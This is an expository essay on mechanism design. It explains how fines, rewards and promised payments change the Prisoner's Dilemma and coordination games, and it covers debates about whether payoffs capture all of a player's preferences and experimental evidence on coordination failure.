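# When changing incentives does not secure cooperation: mechanism design and agents who want something other than the game's payoffs

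## Games, payoffs and mechanisms

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that starts with a desired result and asks which rules, if any, would bring it about. The economist Eric Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, calls it the "engineering" side of the field, since most theorists instead try to predict what existing institutions will produce. One use of the theory is to secure cooperation between parties who would each gain by letting the other down. A fine or a subsidy can make cooperating the choice that pays best.

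Whether a change in incentives leads the parties to cooperate depends on what they want. A fine will usually influence someone who cares about money, but it may have little effect on someone who wants a rival ruined or thinks the required act is wrong. The designer therefore has to assume something about the parties' preferences, and the simplest assumption is that each wants as much as possible for itself.

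Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose too, supplies the terms for stating the problem exactly.

### One game

In a game, each player has a set of actions, and every combination of the players' actions has a consequence for each player. A game with two players and two actions each can be written as a small payoff table. In the table below, the players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who picks the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who picks the column. These are material payoffs, written x, meaning the money, points or resources that players receive under the rules of the game.

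| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with numbers from *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), a research agenda on cooperation among AI agents. We assume for now that both players are own-payoff maximizers, meaning that each cares only about getting more x for itself.

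A best reply is the action that is best for a player given what the other player does. If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 4 and cooperating brings 3. If the other player defects, defecting brings 1 and cooperating brings 0. Defecting is the best reply in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, and the player can choose it without predicting what the other will do. The other player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

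*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) divides the incentive to defect into two payoff differences, greed and fear. Greed is what a player gains by defecting when the other player cooperates, which in this game is 4 − 3 = 1. Fear is what a player avoids losing by defecting when the other player defects, which is 1 − 0 = 1. Defection is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma because both are present, whereas other social dilemmas have only one.

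A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting.

An equilibrium need not rest on dominant strategies, though. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two agents who jointly provide a service, each choosing the quality of its own part from 0 to 7. The service is as good as its weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower number or 2 if they tied. If both choose 7, both get 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, the other then does better by dropping to 5, and so on down to 0. No single quality is best against every choice the other agent could make (6 is the best reply to 7, and 0 is the best reply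 to 1), yet in the only equilibrium both agents choose 0 and get 2 each. This happens even though they agree almost entirely about what a good result would be.

### Two redesigns

Incentive redesign changes the material payoffs or the rules and leaves the players as they are. Consider two ways of doing it to the Prisoner's Dilemma above. In one, the designer fines each defector 2. In the other, the designer pays each player a reward of 1.5 when both cooperate, and otherwise nothing. A single player's material payoffs then look like this:

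| | Original game | With the fine | With the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | −1 | 1 |

With the fine, cooperating is a dominant strategy. A player gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting if the other cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the other defects. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect, because greed and fear are both 1 in the original game and a fine reduces both by the same amount. If the players respond as the designer expects, both cooperate and neither pays the fine.

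The reward removes greed as a reason to defect, because cooperating is now the best reply to a cooperator (4.5 against 4). Fear remains a reason, because defecting is still the best reply to a defector (1 against 0). The game therefore has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, leaving aside one in which both players randomize. It is now a stag hunt, which Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen introduce in *Philosophy of Game Theory* with the story behind the name. Two hunters have lost sight of each other. Together they can catch a deer, but alone each can catch only a hare. Both would rather share the deer, but a hunter who waits for it while the other goes after a hare will go hungry.

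Which equilibrium the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. If a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, the expected payoff is 4.5p from cooperating and 4p + (1 − p) from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if p is above two thirds. Because this threshold is above one half, game theorists would call mutual defection the risk-dominant equilibrium, the safer one to play when unsure what the other will do. A larger reward lowers the threshold, and a reward of 10 brings it down to one tenth. But no reward of this kind, however large, makes cooperating dominant, because the designer pays it only when both players cooperate, and a player whose partner defects still does better by defecting.

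Dominant strategies and payoff-dominant equilibria are easy to confuse. A strategy is dominant if it is a player's best choice whatever the others do. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. The reward makes mutual cooperation payoff-dominant, since each player gets 4.5 from it and 1 from the other equilibrium, but it does not make cooperating a dominant strategy. Dominant strategies can also lead to a poor outcome. In the original game, defecting is dominant, although both players would do better if both cooperated. Mutual cooperation is not payoff-dominant in that game because it is not an equilibrium.

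If cooperation is payoff-dominant, players who find themselves cooperating would be glad of it and have no reason to stop, but they may not start. To predict that they will, the designer needs one assumption about what the players want and another about what they believe about each other. If cooperation is a dominant strategy, the designer needs only the assumption about what they want.

### What a mechanism is

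A mechanism is a set of permitted actions and a rule that turns the chosen actions into outcomes and payments. The fined game and the rewarded game are two mechanisms for the same pair of players. Leonid Hurwicz began the theory in 1960, and Maskin and Roger Myerson refined and applied it, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007). The three shared that year's economics prize.

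The running example spares its designer the difficulty that occupied them most. The designer knows what the players should do and only has to make it worth their while. More often the right outcome depends on something that only the players know. Maskin illustrates this with an energy authority that must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob, who rank the fuels differently depending on how much weight they currently give to the future:

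| | Alice, best to worst | Bob, best to worst | Authority's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| State 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

The authority does not know which state holds. If it asks Alice and Bob, and tosses a coin when their answers conflict, Alice always says "state 2" because she prefers gas to oil in both states, and Bob always says "state 1" because he prefers oil to gas in both. Their answers always conflict, so the coin chooses the fuel. In Maskin's mechanism, Alice instead picks Top or Bottom and Bob picks Left or Right. Top and Left yield oil, Top and Right coal, Bottom and Left nuclear power, and Bottom and Right gas. In state 1, Left is dominant for Bob, and Alice's best reply is Top, which gives oil. In state 2, Bottom is dominant for Alice, and Bob's best reply is Right, which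 gives gas. The authority gets the right fuel in both states without learning which state holds, even though neither Alice nor Bob cares about its aims. It does have to know how they would rank the fuels in each state.

A mechanism is incentive-compatible when the players' own interests lead them to do what it requires. In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) imagines a mediator who collects private information from everyone and then recommends an action to each player. The plan is incentive-compatible if being honest with the mediator and obeying the recommendations form an equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) presents Hurwicz's original notion as stricter, requiring truth-telling to be a dominant strategy. If the mediator recommends "cooperate" to both players, obeying is an equilibrium under both the fine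 and the reward, so both redesigns meet Myerson's definition. Only the fine would meet a definition that required obedience to be a dominant strategy.

A mechanism can pass the weaker test and still have bad equilibria alongside the good one, and this happens in practice as well as in examples. In a double auction, the buyer and the seller each name a price, and they trade if the buyer's price is higher. The Academy cites work by Leininger, Linhart and Radner, who found that this auction has infinitely many equilibria, some as good as private information allows and some that benefit nobody. In 1977, Maskin worked out when a designer can build a mechanism whose equilibria are all good.

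Players may also be free to stay out. Individual rationality, or the participation constraint, requires that no player be worse off for taking part. In the running example, a player who would otherwise get 1 from mutual defection will join the game with fines to get 3. A player who has been getting 4 by defecting against a partner who cooperates will join only if compelled.

Requiring both properties at once can prevent worthwhile sales, and Myerson computes how often in an example with a single object. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller and either $20 or $100 to a buyer. Each knows only their own figure and thinks the other's two figures equally likely. A mediator asks for both figures and, whenever the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between them. A seller with a value of $0 who admits it will sell at $10 half the time and at $50 the other half, for an expected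 profit of $30. If she claims $80 instead, she sells only half the time but at $90, for an expected profit of $45. She therefore lies, and if the buyer has lied as well, a sale that would have benefited both falls through. The best plan that treats the two sides alike, keeps them honest and makes neither regret taking part has to call off one in six of the sales between a $0 seller and a $20 buyer or between an $80 seller and a $100 buyer. Overall, a worthwhile sale fails with probability 1/12. Harder bargaining would not recover these sales, because every equilibrium of every bargaining procedure has an equivalent among these honest plans. This result is the revelation principle, which several theorists proved independently in the 1970s.

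### Enforcement and binding agreements

All of this assumes that players take only permitted actions and that every defector is fined. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, denies the common claim that Nash equilibria are self-enforcing. A player who cannot gain by switching to another legal action may still gain by switching to an illegal one, such as hiding the defection. In the running example, if the designer catches half of all defectors, a fine of 2 lowers a defector's payoff by 1 on average, which equals the gain from defecting. At any lower rate of detection, defecting is dominant again.

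The players would not need the fine if they could sign a binding contract. Game theorists call a game cooperative when coalitions of players can make agreements that something outside the game enforces, and non-cooperative when they cannot. The names do not describe how well the players behave. Conitzer and Oesterheld admit it is confusing that their work on cooperative AI belongs mostly to non-cooperative game theory. With an enforceable contract, the two players of the running example would agree to cooperate and get 3 each. Without one, they can still promise to cooperate, but each gets more by defecting, 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Redesigning the game is a way to get the effect of a contract when the players cannot write one themselves.

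### What the designer can change

Hurwicz also distinguishes a mechanism from a game. A mechanism links actions to physical outcomes, and a game adds a number for how each player feels about those outcomes. In his example, the outcome of the 2000 American election was that Mr. Bush won, which was the same for everyone, and the payoff was how each participant felt about it. His "payoff" is what other writers call utility, written U, a number representing how a player ranks outcomes, all things considered. Material payoffs are part of the outcome. Hurwicz points out that legislators can change a mechanism directly but can affect utilities only through the mechanism.

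The comparison of 3 with 2 that made cooperating dominant was between values of x, and it determined the players' choices because each player's U was assumed to rise with its own x and depend on nothing else. Suppose instead that one player wants the other to have less. If the other cooperates in the fined game, this player can cooperate, which gives each of them 3, or defect, which gives it 2 and the other nothing. It may well prefer to defect. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen would reply that a properly written payoff table already includes everything that could affect a player's choice, though the consequences of this convention are disputed. But a designer who sets fines and rewards can change only x, the material payoffs, while the players act on U, their utility. The designer therefore needs to know when a change in material payoffs will produce the intended change in utility.

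## Do a game's payoffs already include everything a player wants?

One objection is that a proper payoff table already includes everything that could affect a player's choice. On this view, a player who defects in the fined game to leave the other with nothing does not contradict game theory. The table should have included that player's wish for the other to have less, so 3 and 2 were the wrong numbers to compare. Cooperating was never the player's dominant strategy, and the designer was wrong about which game the player was in. If the objection holds, no preference can lie outside the payoffs, and it makes no sense to ask how incentives work on players who want something other than the payoffs.

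The objector can also supply the right numbers. Suppose the player's utility is its own material payoff minus the other player's. In the fined game its utilities are then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| **Defect** | 2 − 0 = 2 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |

Defecting is dominant, because 2 is more than 0 and 0 is more than −2. The fine fails to secure cooperation even though the player does what game theory predicts for someone with these utilities.

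### Choices and preferences

The game theorist Ken Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, calls the analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma trivial and the attempts to refute it fallacious, because he derives the payoffs from what the players would choose. In passages that Lehtinen (2011) quotes in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, Binmore asks what a player would do if it knew the other would cooperate, and what it would do if it knew the other would defect. For each case in which the player would defect, he gives defecting the larger payoff. The payoff is larger because the player would defect, so it cannot also be the player's reason for defecting. On this view, a player who cooperates was not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since a player in one would have defected.

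The theory of revealed preference does not assume that people are selfish. As Binmore explains in *Economic Man—or Straw Man?*, economists do not believe that people respond only to money. They hold that anyone who chooses consistently behaves as though maximizing something, and they try to infer what it is from some choices in order to predict others. The prisoner's dilemma can therefore trap people whatever their goals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* also notes.

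Lehtinen accepts half of this. He agrees that a theorist should put every motive into the payoffs when modelling a game and then leave them alone when analysing it. He denies that the players' choices in a game could define their payoffs in that game, and he gives an example. Player 1 goes left or right, and player 2 then picks one of two outcomes:

| Player 1 goes | Player 2 can pick | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
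|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | 2 | 4 |
| Left | D | 0 | 3 |
| Right | B | 3 | 2 |
| Right | C | 0 | 3 |

Player 1 likes B best. But if player 1 moved right, player 2 would choose C, so player 1 moves left and gets A. It would be a mistake to infer from this choice that player 1 prefers A to B. We also can't tell from player 2's choices how player 2 ranks A and B, because player 2 never chooses between them.

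In an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, who then accepts or refuses. Darcy would rather she accepted, but no choice could reveal this preference, even outside the game, because he cannot choose between her accepting and her refusing. *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously* (Hausman 2015) points out that the same is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player prefers that the other cooperate but neither controls what the other does. Hausman concludes that the utilities in a game are "total subjective comparative evaluations", states of mind that combine with beliefs to explain choices. "Total" means that they include everything the player considers relevant.

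The dispute affects what one may conclude when a player cooperates in what looked like a Prisoner's Dilemma. Binmore holds that the game must have been a different one. Lehtinen thinks this is usually right, but allows that the game may have been a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the player chose irrationally. Binmore, Lehtinen and Hausman all hold that a complete table of utilities would include all of the player's preferences, so the objection survives even if revealed preference theory is wrong.

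### Commitment and the last apple

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy, where another person's welfare affects one's own, from commitment, where a person knowingly chooses an act that leaves them worse off than another act would, perhaps out of duty. If utility meant personal welfare, the payoffs would leave out commitment. According to Lehtinen, Binmore replies that both belong in the payoffs, which is reasonable if U ranks outcomes all things considered, as it does here.

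Sen's fruit example is harder to fit into a game's payoffs. A guest offered a bowl with one apple takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. If the bowl holds two apples, she takes one. She has chosen taking nothing over taking an apple, and then the reverse, which violates the consistency that revealed preference theory requires. An apple's value to her depends on the menu, meaning the set of options she chooses from.

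Binmore would remove the inconsistency by treating taking the last apple in front of people who disapprove as a different outcome from taking one of two apples. Lehtinen asks how the theorist knew to separate them. The choices show only a reversal, and seeing the reason for it takes some knowledge of manners. How an outcome comes about can also matter. In *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, Beckmann (2005) discusses a case in which part of what matters about a distribution is whether everyone had an equal chance in the draw.

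Choices that look consistent can mislead as well. Lehtinen imagines a man who hates milk and always refuses it at home in Germany. As a guest of Bedouin hosts, he drinks two glasses because he has heard that drinking less would be very impolite. On a later visit he can manage only one. An observer who records only "milk" or "no milk" sees him choose milk on both visits and has no reason to suspect a mistake.

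A designer who sees people cooperating may not know whether they do it for the money or for a reason that holds only under the present arrangements. A redesign that adds a fine, or removes an option that nobody used, may also change how a player values the options that remain.

### What an experiment can reject

Experimental economists pay their subjects, so they control x but have to guess at U. *Testing game theory* (Weibull 2000) therefore distinguishes a game from a game protocol, which consists of the possible moves, who knows what, and the material consequences. Like Hurwicz's mechanism, a protocol becomes a game only when combined with the players' preferences.

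Weibull's main example has a proposer who can offer to split a sum of money equally or to keep 90 percent of it. An equal split takes effect at once. The responder can reject the unequal one, and then both get nothing. Early experimenters predicted that the proposer would try to keep 90 percent and that the responder would accept. Weibull finds five hypotheses in this prediction:

1. The responder prefers 10 percent to nothing.
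2. The responder acts on that preference.
3. The proposer knows both of these things, or is confident enough of them.
4. The proposer prefers 90 percent to half.
5. The proposer acts on what it knows and prefers.

When many proposers offered more than predicted, some researchers claimed that people violate the equilibrium concept. Weibull replies that the experiments showed only that at least one of the five hypotheses was false, and that the first was already doubtful.

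He also counts the games that fit the protocol. Play can end in three ways. If there are no ties, each player can rank these in six orders, so there are 36 possible games. In one of them, the responder likes the equal split best and would rather both got nothing than accept 10 percent. A proposer who wants 90 percent but knows the responder's ranking will offer half, as the equilibrium concept predicts. The fined Prisoner's Dilemma can end in four ways, so the same count gives 24 rankings for each player and 576 games. Cooperating is dominant for a player in only 6 of the 24 rankings. The rankings are not equally likely, but the fine alone does not exclude any of them.

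A designer could ask the players how they rank the outcomes. Weibull suggests that experimenters do this, but he sees two difficulties. First, players who expect to play afterwards may lie. For example, a manager who cares only about profit can gain if competitors believe that he is after sales. Second, the players' rankings may depend on each other. Weibull imagines a younger sibling who wants whatever the older one wants, and an older sibling who wants to be different. Each may change their ranking after learning the other's, and there may be no pair of rankings on which both would settle, in which case the protocol does not correspond to any game.

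In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) raises another worry about inferring preferences from behaviour, which is that a utility function with enough parameters can fit anything people do. He therefore asks whether a function fitted to one situation predicts behaviour in another. He thinks that the functions economists have built to include concern for others do not. Somewhat more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play a Prisoner's Dilemma. But in experiments where people can contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, about 90 percent contribute nothing after playing repeatedly against new opponents. A utility function fitted to the first round would predict behaviour in the last round badly.

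Binmore suspects that beginners bring a habit from everyday life, where they meet the same people repeatedly. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran such an experiment among the Orma, an East African people, her research assistants recognized it as "the harambee game", after the village collections that pay for schools and similar projects. Villagers enforce contributions to a harambee, but nobody did so in the experiment. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri instead treats social norms as changing people's utility functions, as Grose and Paternotte explain. A designer would want to know which explanation fits a given group, because members who cooperate out of habit may stop once they learn how the new game works, whereas those who prefer to conform could keep cooperating.

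The evidence on learning supports the modest claim that most experienced and adequately paid people in developed economies behave as though they care little about anything except their own payoff. Binmore grants that a tenth or so keep contributing and that practice changes little in ultimatum games, where people turn down money. He also argues that institutions should be able to withstand knaves, because knaves will eventually turn up and exploit any loophole. Tax authorities audit for this reason. This is good advice against greed, but the knave in this tradition wants money, and a fine that deters him may not deter someone who would pay to see another player lose.

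### What the designer can see

The objection is right about how to analyse a game. Once the payoff table contains U, a theorist cannot cite another motive to explain why a player might pass up its dominant strategy. But a designer has only x to work with and must guess what else the player wants. Saying that the designer put the player in the wrong game describes how the fine failed, but the player still defects.

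We can write a player's utility as

U = x + w,

where w is whatever the player cares about besides its own material payoff, in the same units. If cooperating involves a w of −5, the player would need 5 extra units of x to make up for it. The equation has no content by itself, since one can always define w as U − x after seeing what a player did. It becomes a claim about the player when one says what w depends on. (It also treats every unit of x as equally valuable, which is a simplification when players face gambles.)

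What matters for a player's choice is how much x and w differ between its two actions. Let f be the fine for defecting in the running example, and let Δw be the value of w if the player cooperates minus its value if the player defects. Cooperating brings f − 1 more x than defecting, whatever the other player does. The player therefore prefers to cooperate if

f − 1 + Δw > 0, or f > 1 − Δw.

Cooperating is dominant only if this holds both when the other player cooperates and when it defects. A player may care far more about some distant cause than about the game and still respond to the fine exactly as an own-payoff maximizer would, if cooperating and defecting serve the cause equally well, because Δw is then zero. A much weaker concern can make the fine ineffective if it bears on only one of the two actions.

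Players fall into four classes according to what w depends on:

| w is | Example | Fine that makes cooperating dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | An own-payoff maximizer | Above 1 |
| A function of others' payoffs | A player who subtracts the other's payoff from its own | Above 4 |
| A function of something the table omits | A player who thinks the cooperative act wrong and counts doing it as a loss of 5 | Above 6 |
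| A function of the incentive itself | A player who values cooperating at 2, but only while there is no fine | None needed; once there is a fine, above 1 |

The second row shows the spiteful player from the start of this section. Cooperating gives the other player 3 more than defecting does, so Δw is −3. The third row can include Sen's commitments and the guest who leaves the last apple. Some players in that class would not cooperate however large the fine. The player in the last row cooperates in the original game because it values cooperating itself at 2 and could gain only 1 by defecting. A fine of 0.5 removes this motive and leaves a gain of 0.5 from defecting, so the player defects.

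The classes can overlap. The guest's reluctance depends on something missing from the payoff table, but a host who adds a second apple to the menu also changes the guest's w. Weibull's siblings are harder to classify because each cares about what the other wants as well as what the other gets.

### From "pays most" to "will be chosen"

A designer who argues that a player will cooperate because cooperating pays most relies on six premises. Each is false for some players or in some situations:

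| Premise | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| 1. Cooperating brings the player more x than defecting, whatever the others do. | Nobody detects the defection, or the designer pays a reward only if the others cooperate too. |
| 2. Some amount of extra x would outweigh everything else the player cares about. | The player has a lexical preference against cooperating. |
| 3. The redesign provides that amount. | The player is spiteful and the fine is only 2. |
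| 4. The redesign does not weaken the player's other motives to cooperate. | The fine crowds those motives out. |
| 5. The player knows what each action will bring. | The player misunderstands the rules or doubts that the designer will collect the fine. |
| 6. The player chooses the action it ranks highest, given what it knows. | The player follows a habit from another game. |

A preference is lexical when one consideration always comes first, so that no gain in another can make up for a loss in it. Crowding out occurs when a payment or penalty weakens a player's other motives to cooperate. The first premise also fails when the designer relies on an incomplete contract, an agreement whose terms cannot cover everything that matters, because a player can then defect in ways the contract does not penalize.

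If a player defects despite the fine, at least one premise on this list is false, but as in the experiments Weibull discusses, the defection alone does not show which. The designer needs to know because the remedies differ. A larger fine will work on the spiteful player in the table above but not on a player with a lexical preference. If the first premise failed because nobody was looking, the designer can increase detection. If the player did not understand the rules, explaining them may be enough.

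For an own-payoff maximizer, w is zero, so any gain in x is enough, and the player has no other motive that a fine could weaken. Premises 2, 3 and 4 then hold whenever premise 1 does, and the designer has to consider only the payoffs and whether the player understands and acts on them.

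## What redesign achieves when players want only their own payoffs

A designer who can see every action and fine players any amount can secure cooperation in any game among players who want only their own payoffs, because a large enough fine outweighs whatever a player would gain by defecting. Most designers have less power. They may be unable to fine anyone, to reward cooperation unless everybody cooperates, or to stop some players from making a deal among themselves. Cooperation can then fail even though no player is spiteful or objects to cooperating. A designer who overlooks this possibility may blame the players' preferences when the incentives are at fault.

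### Promises that rarely fall due

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outside party that can influence players only by promising payments that depend on what they do. The players believe its promises, but it cannot fine anyone, forbid an action or change the rules. The party wants to spend as little as possible.

In one example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. If both choose the same provider, it works at half speed for each of them.

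| | Agent 2 uses the fast one | Agent 2 uses the slow one |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 uses the fast one** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1 uses the slow one** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The party wants the agents to use different providers. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both use the fast one, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both use the slow one. If agent 2 uses the fast provider, agent 1 now gets 13 from the fast one and 4 from the slow one. If agent 2 uses the slow provider, agent 1 gets 6 from the fast one and 2 from the slow one. The fast provider is therefore dominant for agent 1. The slow provider is dominant for agent 2, who gets 4 from it rather than 3 if agent 1 uses the fast one, and 12 rather than 6 if agent 1 uses the slow one. The agents therefore use different providers, and the party owes nothing because neither promise applies.

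Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest price of securing a particular combination of actions a\* is

k(a\*) = Σᵢ maxₐᵢ [xᵢ(aᵢ, a\*₋ᵢ) − xᵢ(a\*)],

where xᵢ is player i's payoff and a\*₋ᵢ stands for the other players' parts in a\*. For each player, one takes the most it could gain by switching while everyone else keeps to a\*, and adds up these gains. The party has to match them because it will actually pay for a\*. Promises about other combinations can be generous, since those combinations will not occur. If a\* is already a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by switching and the price is zero.

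In the running example, a player whose partner cooperates gains 4 − 3 = 1 by defecting. The price of mutual cooperation is therefore 1 + 1 = 2. The party can pay 1 to each player when both cooperate and promise 2 to anyone who cooperates alone, which gives a player these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 |

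Cooperating is now never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player defects. Monderer and Tennenholtz count this as dominance. A party that wants cooperating to be strictly better whatever the other player does can add a cent to each payment.

The designer never has to pay what was promised to lone cooperators, but the promise removes fear as a reason to defect. The reward of 1.5 came without such a promise, so it left mutual defection as a second equilibrium, and it cost the designer 3 when it worked. A designer who has already offered that reward can remove the second equilibrium at no further cost by also promising 2 to anyone who cooperates alone. The fine of 2 was cheaper than either scheme, since nobody who cooperated had to pay it and the designer paid nothing. A designer without the power to take money has to pay 2 to secure cooperation in this game.

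The party must be credible and able to observe the actions it pays for, so it cannot use promises to fill the gaps in an incomplete contract. Monderer and Tennenholtz also assume that everyone's payoffs are in a common monetary unit and that the party's payments are added to them. If players do not randomize, the weaker assumption that each wants more money for itself and cares about nothing else is enough. Cooperating brings such a player at least as much money as defecting in each case, so it is a best choice whatever the player's attitude to risk.

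The price depends on the players acting separately. When the two agents use different providers, they get 6 + 4 = 10 between them. If both use the fast one, the party owes agent 1 the promised 10, and the agents get 13 + 3 = 16 between them. Agent 1 could then give 3 to agent 2, leaving them with 10 and 6 instead of 6 and 4. If the agents could bind themselves to such a deal, the party would have to pay the 10 instead of nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the party can avoid this by limiting how much it promises. The players get 8 in total, including the payments, if both cooperate, and 4 plus the promised payment if only one does. A promise between 1 and 4 therefore makes cooperating dominant without making it worthwhile for the players to collude.

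The problem is harder when the players have private information, because the party cannot always secure an equilibrium for free. It is also harder when the party would accept any of several outcomes. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that finding the cheapest set of promises is then NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

### Choosing between equilibria

If the designer offers only a reward for mutual cooperation, each player must think the other is likely enough to cooperate before cooperating is worthwhile. The threshold probability is 1/r for a reward of r, so it is two thirds for a reward of 1.5 and one half for a reward of 2.

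*When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), describes a criterion that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed for deciding which of two equilibria is safer. For each equilibrium, one multiplies together the amounts each player would lose by being the only one to depart from it. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. With a reward of 1.5, a player who departs from mutual cooperation gets 4 instead of 4.5, so the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A player who departs from mutual defection gets 0 instead of 1, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1, and mutual defection is risk-dominant. To make mutual cooperation risk-dominant instead, the designer would have to offer each player more than 2, or more than 4 in total, which is twice what it costs to make cooperating dominant with a well-chosen promise.

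This calculation requires knowing more about the players' utility than that each wants a larger material payoff for itself. Comparing expected payoffs treats every unit of x as equally valuable, which assumes that the players are risk-neutral. Suppose instead that a player's utility is the square root of its material payoff. It still wants only more for itself, but it values each further unit less. With a reward of 1.5, this player would cooperate only if it thought the other would do so with a probability above 0.89, instead of 0.67.

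Harsanyi and Selten would not have predicted mutual defection here, because their theory applies risk dominance only when payoff dominance does not settle the matter. Their view is appealing because both players like mutual cooperation best and both know it. But Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, argues that this knowledge does not give self-interested players a reason to cooperate. In his example, two players each choose H or L. They get 6 each if both choose H, 3 each if both choose L, and nothing otherwise. H is the better choice only for a player who expects the other to choose H, so neither player has a reason to choose H unless the other has one.

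Colman argues that a player with no idea what the other will do cannot justify choosing H by treating both choices as equally likely. That assumption gives H an expected payoff of 3 and L one of 1.5, but if the reasoning were sound, the other player would follow it too and choose H for certain, so the choices would not be equally likely. People can still coordinate. When Thomas Schelling asked people to match each other's choice of heads or tails, 86 percent chose heads, although nothing in the payoffs favoured it. Colman's complaint is that the standard theory cannot explain this success. A designer who wants to know whether players will find the better equilibrium therefore has to look at what people do.

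### The minimum-effort experiments

The best-known evidence comes from Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives a detailed account of the design. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates played a game in which each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. In dollars, a student earned

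0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Some of the resulting payoffs were:

| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

If everyone chooses the same effort, no student gains by changing alone. Raising effort costs 10 cents and brings nothing, while lowering it saves 10 cents but loses 20. The game therefore has seven equilibria in which nobody randomizes. Everyone prefers the one with an effort of 7, so the students have no conflict of interest. But a student who chooses 7 earns only 10 cents if a single other student chooses 1, whereas choosing 1 guarantees 70 cents.

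The students' first choices varied widely. Within ten rounds, 72 percent were choosing the lowest effort, and it was the most common final choice in every session. The experimenters then removed the cost of effort, which made 7 a weakly dominant strategy (never worse than another choice and sometimes better). With no cost, 84 percent chose 7 immediately, and 96 percent were choosing it by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 percent were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds.

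The same people cooperated almost unanimously when cooperating was dominant and hardly at all when it was only payoff-dominant. Their success in the middle phase did not carry over. They had learned that others would choose 7 when it was safe, which is a poor guide to what others will do when it is risky. Even with 96 percent choosing 7, not every group reached full efficiency, because one low choice reduces everyone's pay. According to Devetag and Ortmann, the middle phase produced a fully efficient precedent in four of six sessions.

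A rough calculation shows why large groups find this game so hard. Suppose a student in a group of 16 thinks that each of the other 15 will independently choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 has a higher expected payoff than choosing 1 only if the chance that all 15 choose 7 is above one half, which means each of them must be more than 95 percent likely to choose it. With a single partner, that partner only has to be more than 50 percent likely to choose 7.

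A wish to earn more than the others is a poor explanation of what the students did in the large groups. It would have given a student a reason to choose 1, because if everyone else chose 7, that student would earn 70 cents and the others 10 cents each. But the same wish should have interfered when some of these students played repeatedly in fixed pairs, and there they coordinated on the efficient outcome. Crawford attributes the large groups' failure to strategic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what other players will do even when everyone knows the payoffs.

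### What restores coordination

Several teams have replicated the slide to the lowest effort, some with groups as small as six. Devetag and Ortmann still conclude from their survey that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, because experimenters have found many ways to prevent it.

Some of these involve the payoffs. When Brandts and Cooper made the best equilibrium more valuable, more of their groups reached it, so a larger reward can help without making cooperation dominant. Lower effort costs also help, as does playing more rounds with less money at stake in each, because players then risk less when they try a higher effort to see whether others follow.

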